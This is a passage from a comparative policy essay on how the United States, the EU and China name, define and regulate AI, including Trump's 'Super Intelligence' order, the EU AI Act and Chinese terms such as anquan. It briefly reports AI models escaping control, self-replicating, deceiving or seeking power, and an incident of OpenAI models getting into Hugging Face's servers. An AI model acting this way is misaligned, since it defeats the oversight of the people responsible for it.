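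Because the new term takes its meaning from section 9401(3), it covers everything the statute does, including the credit-scoring program. Trump's reasons for the change, however, concern "today's frontier systems", the few most advanced models. In *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis published the following day, Dickey concludes that the immediate change is linguistic.

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence". He also had to consider whether existing references to AI in statutes should change and whether the president should take further action. This part of the order was the most likely to have legal effects. Wiley Rein lists the laws that a new definition might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and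 federal research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

The 60 days ended on 28 November, and no draft appears to have become public by then. Kratsios may have submitted one privately. But on 6 December, in an article about how confusing people found the term "Super Intelligence", Giella still gave the 2020 definition as current.

If the drafters keep the old definition under the new name, a simple prediction program will legally count as super intelligent. If they write a definition based on capability, they will have to specify how to measure it, and they could leave ordinary AI outside laws that Congress meant to cover it. Defining both terms would be the most sensible solution, but it would bring back the name that Trump wants the government to stop using. Congress would have to vote on any of these options.

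### The White House Accord

On the day of the order, the White House also unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with technology companies. The accord is separate from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Tangermann (2026), in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*, calls it nonbinding and lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. A document that Trump posted the same day also carried the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

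Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a description of the industry accord as a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation, which means no court will enforce it. Vice President Vance presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

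Biden also obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, including promises to test models before release. Three months later, he issued an executive order that made some reporting compulsory. Trump has offered his accord as an alternative to rules. If a company breaks it, the government's main options are to embarrass the company or withdraw White House favour. That may be a stronger penalty under this president than it sounds, but it depends on whether he minds the breach.

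### Does the new name change policy?

There is good evidence that the renaming is mostly branding. Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for more than a year before he chose a replacement, and he seems to have chosen it largely for its sound. After the UN speech he polled his followers on "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc. "Superior" had won at least one of the earlier polls. Politico's report on the order, quoted by Political Wire, describes an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

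Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Six of the 12 science projects in a recent Department of Energy announcement still have "AI" in their names. On 13 November, with all flights in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI could have caused the failure. He first corrected the reporter, saying, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember."

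Tangermann argues that the term is little more than a loyalty test, since the people outside government who use it tend to have something to gain from Trump. This fits the behaviour of several executives, including Musk, who said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Zuckerberg, who used the new term on an earnings call. It also fits Trump's description of people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

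The opposing case is that the name commits the government to a race towards superhuman machines. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", Trump said on the day of the UN speech, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On another occasion he said there would probably be no second place. If he means this, restraint is irrational, because a country that slows down for safety loses everything. In October he also announced a government body called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). An official who has called the whole industry "Super Intelligence" will find it harder to argue in public for limits on superintelligence.

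But the new name publicises a race whose main policies were already in place. Trump made dominance the goal in January 2025, 20 months before he spoke at the UN, and the chip restrictions began under Biden. The order gives instructions on vocabulary and definitions, but it sets no date for building a superhuman system and starts no programme to build one. When the Commerce Department turned AISI into CAISI, it changed the centre's tasks as well as its title, and nothing comparable has happened this time. Even Clayton's group has done some fairly ordinary work, such as guidance for companies on AI compliance.

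This could change if Trump extends the name "Super Intelligence" to the private sector. At the end of November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. A company whose only AI is a customer-service chatbot might then have to call it "Super Intelligence" when reporting to investors, even though the commission's job is to prevent misleading statements.

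### An existing term

Another objection is that "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) describes it in *'Super Intelligence'*. Nick Bostrom, who did the most to popularise the term, uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Today's best models beat people in some domains, but not in nearly all of them, as this definition requires. Walker notes that it was unclear whether Trump meant the older idea, and the White House did not immediately answer a question about it.

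Using the same term for different things can mislead readers about policy. On 23 September, the day after the speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity. Six days later, Trump signed an order to celebrate "Super Intelligence", a term he used for every system in section 9401(3). Someone who reads the two documents together could wrongly conclude that Sanders wants to ban credit scoring, or that Trump has endorsed a machine able to wipe out humanity. The industry usually writes the older term as one word and the order uses two capitalised words, but they sound the same when spoken.

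The older meaning may also undermine the rebranding, because people who already worry about losing control of AI will not find "super" much more reassuring than "artificial". "Sometimes it might be too super", Trump said on 4 December, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Congress, the states and adoption

In September 2026 Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Sanders–Casar bill is among the most restrictive. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor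 characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Like many of the people racing to build superintelligence, the sponsors accept that AI may lead to it, but they disagree with those people about whether anyone should build it. Casar, who was enthusiastic about AI's potential in medicine, criticised voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Progressives wrote the bill, and Congress has passed little on AI, so the bill is better evidence of how wide the American debate has become than of what the law will be. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted a "more measured approach".

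Other members have smaller aims. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that is close to or has reached the "high bar of super ...", rather than use it for AI in general. That would roughly restore the term's old meaning.

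States don't have to follow the president's vocabulary, and their own AI laws use other terms. The day after the order, Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government used. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so they now answer to two governments that disagree on what to call the technology.

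Many executive branch officials work on adoption, which resembles Beijing's AI Plus policy much more than a race to superintelligence. The 2025 action plan argued that slow uptake by large, established organisations was holding AI back more than any shortage of models. In the June 2026 order, the White House took credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry". Trump often treats the two aims as one. When he talked about America.gov, a new website for asking questions about government information, he again said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

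## The European Union: AI as a product that carries risk

The EU's central text on AI is the AI Act of 2024, a law much of which resembles European product laws for lifts, toys and medical devices. Since 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also promoted AI as a source of growth, much as the Chinese government does. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed the part of the Act that most resembles these product laws, days before it was due to apply.

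### A law for the single market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and no treaty article covers AI safety as such. Legislators based the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows them to harmonise national rules that would otherwise obstruct trade between member states. The Act's preamble therefore begins with the internal market. Some member states were already exploring their own AI rules, and legislators worried that a company would face different requirements in each country.

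The Commission would probably have had to present its law as a market measure even if it had feared superintelligence above all else. The product language is therefore weaker evidence of what Europeans think AI is than it appears. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the treaties leave those matters to member states.

The Act is modelled on CE marking, the system behind the letters "CE" on a toy or a phone charger. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, which is one of the Act's "high-risk" uses. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage the tool's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It will then carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets these requirements, usually by following European technical standards.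 For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, the company assesses itself. Outside inspectors, or "notified bodies", deal mainly with biometric systems and with AI in products that already need outside inspection. Legislators limited the inspectors' role partly because professional certifiers had little experience with AI.

The company can then add the CE marking and sell the tool anywhere in the EU, and member states may not create unjustified obstacles to its sale. If the company later changes the tool substantially, the law treats it as a new system that needs a new assessment. Changes that result from the tool learning from its users do not require a new assessment if the company planned for them and assessed them at the start.

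Guo and Zhang found "conformity assessment" and "notified body" at the centre of the EU's vocabulary on AI. Their sample includes the Act, so the finding partly reflects the legal template that legislators chose.

Traditional product law protects health and safety. The Act adds fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, and its preamble calls for AI to be "a tool for people", which is close to Xi's "trusted tool". Respect for rights is harder to certify than the safety of a lift, because an inspector can measure the load at which a cable breaks, but no equally settled test exists for whether a hiring tool treats people fairly. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, similarly describes threats to democracy and rights as more diffuse than the physical dangers of AI in medical equipment. A CE marking will probably give buyers less information about a hiring tool than about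 a lift.

### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system by seven elements, mostly in the OECD's wording. The tool that ranks job applicants meets all seven.

| Wording in the Act | Meaning | In the hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "machine-based system" | It runs on machines | It is software on an employer's server |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | It can work with some independence from people | It scores applicants without a recruiter approving each score |
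| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may keep learning in use, but need not | It may adjust when recruiters reject its suggestions |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers may state its goals, or it may pick them up from data | It looks for good engineers, and may also learn to favour people who resemble past recruits |
| "infers" how to generate outputs | It derives a way of getting from input to output | It learned from old hiring records what to reward |
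| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Examples of outputs | It produces a ranked shortlist |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The output affects something outside the system | Some applicants get interviews and others don't |

Of the definition's elements, inference excludes the most software. If a manager types in a rule that rejects everyone without a degree, the program that applies it is not AI under the Act, although it may harm applicants more than the learning tool does. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. The preamble also notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI share this concern, but the definition does not develop it.

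None of the definition's seven elements measures capability. The definition also does not single out AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission says on its help pages that agents are not a separate legal category because the existing definitions cover them.

### A technology with no single use

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict conditions for high-risk uses. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be recognisable as AI, and most other uses would face no new duties. This design depends on each system having an "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) sets out in its instructions and advertising.

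A hiring tool has a specific purpose, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 while EU legislators were still negotiating, does not. The same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and explain a prescription. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised the legislators. If they had classified the model by its riskiest possible use, OpenAI would have needed to certify it as a medical adviser even for people who only wanted poems. If they had relied on OpenAI's stated purpose, the company would have had few duties, even though it knew the most about the model.

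Negotiators considered the terms "foundation model" and "frontier model" before settling on "general-purpose AI model". Under the preamble, a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The size threshold is low, since a model with a billion parameters can now run on a phone. Providers must document their models for companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some of these duties do not apply to free and open-source models.

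Article 3 originally defined 68 terms, none of them AGI or superintelligence. Its definition of a general-purpose model requires the model to perform many tasks competently, but does not compare it with people.

### Systemic risk

Legislators created a further category for the most advanced models, based on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to these capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because it could do wide harm to the public. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

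A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, and a provider can argue that its model's specific characteristics should exempt it. Providers must evaluate models in this category, especially before first release, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces the passage). They must also reduce the risks they find and protect the model against cyberattacks.

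This added a capability-based idea to a law otherwise based on how AI is used. The provider has these duties even if nobody has yet used the model for anything dangerous. But the law compares a model's capabilities with those of other models, so the best models would count as high-impact whether they were harmless or far more capable than people. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include models that escape human control or copy themselves, alongside discrimination and disinformation. The European law therefore mentions some of the worries that Americans associate with AGI, but doesn't use the term.

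Carey thinks the concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves. In finance, where the term is well established, it means that one failure sets off others among connected institutions. In the Act, much of the danger comes from a model's effects on society, a far larger and vaguer subject. Carey argues that legislators left much of the work of defining these risks to the companies that build the models. This is a serious weakness, though it is hard to see who else knew enough in 2023 to define them.

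Carey also objects that the Act classes a model as either posing systemic risk or not, which abandons the principle of matching duties to the degree of risk. This seems too strong, because ordinary general-purpose models have lighter duties and open-source ones lighter still. A better objection is that the Act treats models separately from systems. The developer assesses systemic risk in the model, but harm comes from the finished system, which may escape close oversight if its use is not on the high-risk list.

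### The AI Office

The Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models. The office's enforcement powers over providers of these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

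The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the office had briefed an advisory forum on the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Neither subject has much to do with single-market rules for products such as lifts and toys.

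When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's servers that summer, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes Benifei's call for the office to use its powers more actively. This is difficult partly because product law mostly applies once a company puts something on the market, while an AI model can do damage during its developer's own tests. The preamble states that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release.

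### Adoption and competitiveness

The application framing also appears in European policy. The Act's preamble promises to promote the "uptake" of trustworthy AI and to make the EU a leader in it. The Commission went much further in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which covers computing power, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules. The plan includes up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for training very large models.

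The Apply AI strategy followed in October 2025, with about €1 billion to encourage AI in sectors such as health care, manufacturing, energy and farming. The Commission urged organisations to adopt an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. It had reason to worry about adoption, since only 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more workers used AI in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The strategy resembles Beijing's AI Plus policy, but it has much less money, and the Commission has no comparable power to direct local governments.

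The general-intelligence framing also appears occasionally in the EU. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI race was far from over. In May she told a budget conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. Her remarks carry far less weight than the Act, but she heads the institution that enforces it.

The two framings came into conflict over the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. Legislators explained that the technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member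 states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

The Omnibus weakens several duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support this. AI in machinery moves largely to the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadlines can keep selling the same design without certifying it, which gives companies a reason to release products early.

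Legislators also used the Omnibus to add bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus is therefore more than a retreat from regulation. The Omnibus is presented as not reducing the level of protection, but this is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when employers can use hiring tools that nobody has had to assess under the Act.

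### What applies in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes made by the Omnibus.

| Duty | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, and measures on staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; some providers of existing generators had until 2 December to add the marks |
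| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Companies do not yet have to follow the parts of the Act that most resemble product law, including conformity assessment and CE marking. The rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late and based partly on capability, are already in force. The European Commission therefore now asks frontier developers about dangerous capabilities and incidents, much as American and British officials do, but it can also impose fines.

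### Rules for models built elsewhere

Critics often object that Europe regulates technology it does not build. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, estimated that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States. Europe has some serious developers, such as Mistral in Paris, but most of the companies with the heaviest duties under the Act are American or Chinese. Critics conclude that the EU is burdening foreign developers and discouraging its own.

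The usual reply is that a company must follow the rules of the market it sells in. A toy made in Shenzhen needs a CE marking to be sold in Lyon, and few people find this strange. Legislators apply the same principle to AI. A provider that sells a model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules. 高 notes that the Act also covers foreign providers of AI systems if organisations in the EU use the output.

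This answers the complaint about fairness well, but it does not settle how much influence the EU has. A developer can choose not to release a model in Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because of the regulatory environment. The threat of losing European customers also does little to prevent harm from a dangerous model that its developer never sells there, even though a cyberattack or an engineered virus created with that model could still reach Europe.

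Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should seek mutual recognition agreements, through which the EU would accept conformity assessments from approved foreign bodies. Such agreements are common for traded goods. They would be useful for hiring tools and medical devices, but they depend on both sides agreeing on what to test, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not use conformity assessment.

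Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act, and its government has concentrated on frontier risks. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

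## Words that do not translate: safety, security and general AI

Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" mostly concerns accidents and side effects, such as a lift falling because of a worn cable, while "security" concerns people who mean harm, such as a hacker who stops the lift. This makes it hard to report in Chinese that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The usual Chinese term for an AI safety institute is 人工智能安全研究所, and a translator would normally write the same thing for "AI security institute".

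The institute's work changed less than its name. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of similar Chinese bodies, describes the British and American institutes of 2024 as focused on whether advanced models had dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them. The British institute was already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, which sounds more like security than safety. After the renaming it kept this work and set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI. It dropped bias, which its original plan had included under "societal impacts". Loss of control, the most typical "safety" worry, stayed on its agenda under the new "security" name. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

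The new name was partly a political signal. Ministers announced it three days after Vice President Vance told a Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Politicians can quickly change the English terms for AI, as later happened in Washington with "super intelligence".

### The many uses of *anquan*

Chinese speakers usually specify the kind of *anquan* they mean by adding another word. 网络安全 is cybersecurity, 国家安全 is national security, and 内容安全, "content security", means keeping banned or unwelcome material away from the public. But 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*", is still ambiguous, because AI can cause an accident, be attacked, threaten the state or produce banned text. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) therefore uses "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't settle the meaning.

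German *Sicherheit*, like the Chinese term, means both safety and security. In the German text of the EU AI Act, which is as binding as the English one, a safety component is a *Sicherheitsbauteil*, cybersecurity is *Cybersicherheit* and national security is *nationale Sicherheit*. French has two words, but *sûreté* means safety at a nuclear plant and security at an airport. Europeans cope because their laws spell out what a company has to do in each case. A Chinese rule that spells out its tests is no harder to understand, but short political phrases with no tests attached are.

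One such phrase is 安全、可靠、可控, which Chinese leaders have used for years to describe the AI they want. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), translates it as "secure, reliable, manageable". A later CISS glossary has "safe, reliable, and controllable". Sheehan thinks that leaders who used the phrase before 2021 were mostly concerned with national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less with whether the systems were technically safe.

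"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous too. It can describe a machine that obeys its operator or a technology that foreigners cannot cut off. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise sets Chinese and English passages from a 2024 Party decision side by side. One of them uses 可控 for supply chains that China wants to protect from outside pressure.

### Seven translations in one article

That decision came from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting where the Party's Central Committee sets economic and social policy for years ahead. One clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, is officially translated as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) uses "AI security supervision system" instead. Official translators had themselves used "security" in some earlier documents, according to *AI Safety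 in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

The word *anquan* appears seven times in Article 51, which contains the clause. The decision's bilingual text includes the official translation.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 公共安全 | public *anquan* | public security |
| 大安全 | big *anquan* | overall safety |
| 安全生产 | *anquan* in production | workplace safety |
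| 食品药品安全 | food and drug *anquan* | food and drug safety |
| 生物安全 | biological *anquan* | biosafety and biosecurity |
| 网络安全 | network *anquan* | cybersecurity |
| 人工智能安全 | AI *anquan* | safety of artificial intelligence |

The translators used two English words for biology because English-speaking specialists distinguish a laboratory leak from a stolen virus. The translators could have written "safety and security" for AI as well, but chose "safety" alone.

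The clause's position is better evidence of its meaning than the English word. The clause follows passages on disaster relief, food, drugs and biological dangers, while generative AI appears separately in Article 40, on managing the internet and public opinion. Sheehan concludes that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public, not chatbot output. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, read it the same way.

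This reading is convincing, but it does not show which threats the Party had in mind. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, was closer to Western worries and called for research on the safety of large models. Article 51 is also in a chapter on national security, so "AI security" would have been a defensible translation.

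### A standard with two English titles

In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document on testing generative AI. The word *anquan* in its title is translated as "security" in the official English version, "Basic security requirements", and as "safety" in CSET's, "Basic Safety Requirements". Much of the document concerns neither hackers, which an American reader might expect from "security", nor accidents, which they might expect from "safety". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists tests for bias, privacy violations and political control over what a model produces. An early version of the document also mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception and help with biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on the document left them out.

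Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Westerners misread Chinese talk of "AI safety", which in his view puts the political security of the regime first. He bases this on the finished standard, released in 2025. It covers 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Colville found that a set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

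Colville's main target is a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on preventing catastrophe. Colville points out that ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the standard, so they probably understood "safety" as the standard does. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two answered only with praise for the government's policy, and the third suggested some programmes but promoted official ones.

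Colville is right about the binding rules, since a company cannot legally launch a public chatbot without passing these tests. His evidence is weaker on the pledge, because the Uyghur question tests only for censorship, and a company that censors its chatbot to satisfy the regulator can still worry that its agents will do something dangerous.

Later Chinese documents also weaken his case. In September 2025, after Colville wrote, TC260's updated AI Safety Governance Framework described a future AI that copies itself, seeks power and competes with humanity for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads the framework as showing growing concern about loss of control. The framework's official English title uses "Safety", but the state newspaper China Daily wrote about "AI security risks" when reporting on it. Chinese officials appear to mean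 both safety and security by AI *anquan*, and so far they have enforced the political part much more strictly.

### AGI or general-purpose AI?

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) causes a different problem because it can mean either AGI, which may not exist yet, or general-purpose AI, which is already on people's phones. *Tongyong* means "general" or "for general use".

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET consider this a false problem. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as "AGI". Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that they use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what researchers mean, but it is less reliable for laws and plans,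 because their drafters may have picked up the phrase after ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats "general-purpose AI" as the more literal translation and warns that "AGI" often implies a far more advanced system.

Chinese experts don't all read the term the same way either. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from June, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". But the 15th Five-Year Plan, released three months earlier, includes an instruction for officials to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Lu may take this to mean general-purpose AI rather than AGI, or may have written the essay before the plan came out.

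A reader can often work out the meaning from the surrounding words:

- "AGI" in brackets settles it.
- 通用大模型, "general-purpose large model", refers to existing products. Chinese lawyers also use 通用人工智能模型 for the general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act.
- A nearby mention of 超级智能, "superintelligence", or of human-level ability points to AGI.
- Officials can register, sell or deploy something that exists. If they talk about exploring a path to it, they probably mean something that doesn't.

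By the last test, the Five-Year Plan probably means AGI. The Politburo's use of the term in April 2023 could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, because it came five months after ChatGPT's release, when a good general-purpose chatbot would have been an ambitious enough goal for most Chinese companies. In such cases a translator should give both meanings, even though the result is awkward to read.

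### Whose frontier?

The Chinese for "frontier", *qianyan* (前沿), is an ordinary word for the leading edge of a field. The Third Plenum decision, in the official English that Bit Wise quotes, sets the "global frontiers of science and technology" as a target for Chinese researchers, so the word has a positive sense there. In English-language AI policy, "frontier" has come to mean the few most capable models, usually with a suggestion of danger.

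Chinese writers can express the narrower sense with 前沿人工智能, "frontier AI", but shorter phrases are harder to interpret. The *People's Daily* piece on the Third Plenum called for "frontier safety technology", which could mean technology for making frontier models safe or just the latest safety technology. Sheehan prefers the first reading because the piece also discusses large models. The 17 companies promised to advance "frontier safety and security research", giving AI agents and "embodied intelligence" (mainly robots) as examples. Concordia AI sees this as matching international priorities. That seems fair for agents, but robots are less prominent in American and British work on frontier risks.

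Some Chinese commentators object to the English term "frontier models". A commentary on the Tsinghua CISS website argues that it draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The objection has some merit, since a government that talks only about frontier risks will mostly consult the companies at the frontier. But the companies with the most capable models would have to be involved in controlling them whatever the models were called.

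### Two glossaries

The most serious attempt to address these problems has come from Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings of scholars and former officials. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS have run such talks on AI and national security since 2019, with 14 rounds held by June 2026. According to an account published by Brookings (2025), participants noticed early that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other.

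In response, each side wrote its own glossary instead of negotiating a single text. The first versions appeared in August 2024 and dealt mainly with weapons and military command. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a February 2025 round in Munich, where the two teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine.

Neither glossary binds a government, but writing separately lets each side show where it disagrees. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), for example, the Americans list three components of "meaningful human control" over weapons. The Chinese experts answer that this is a concept from academic papers, not an official military term, and give their own understanding of it.

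The entries on "loss of control" are the most relevant to frontier risks. The Chinese word is *shikong* (失控), which people also use for a skidding car. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI, and proposes one.

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
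| --- | --- | --- |
| Core meaning | People are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise and intervene |
| Causes or forms it names | Misalignment, deception, self-improvement, self-replication | Mismatched objectives, failures of resource management, "evolutionary drift"; also the spread of knowledge about weapons |
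| Legal comparison | None | Tests from international law for a state's control over armed groups |

The Chinese definition is broader. Suppose a warehouse robot misunderstands an instruction and stacks boxes in the wrong aisle until a worker switches it off. This incident meets Li's definition because the robot failed to pursue the intended goal, but it does not meet the American one because the worker could stop the robot.

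The difference is larger for weapons. Li counts terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as "loss of control", because the authorities have lost control of the knowledge. American researchers usually call this "misuse" and treat it separately, because the AI is doing what its user wants. An American proposal for talks on "loss of control" might therefore cover only runaway systems, while a Chinese delegation could reasonably bring a paper on terrorism.

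The two entries still overlap a good deal. Both cover a system that people can no longer supervise, and the Chinese framework that Li quotes also mentions self-replication. Negotiators could start with that case and leave out the warehouse robot.

### Is the ambiguity useful?

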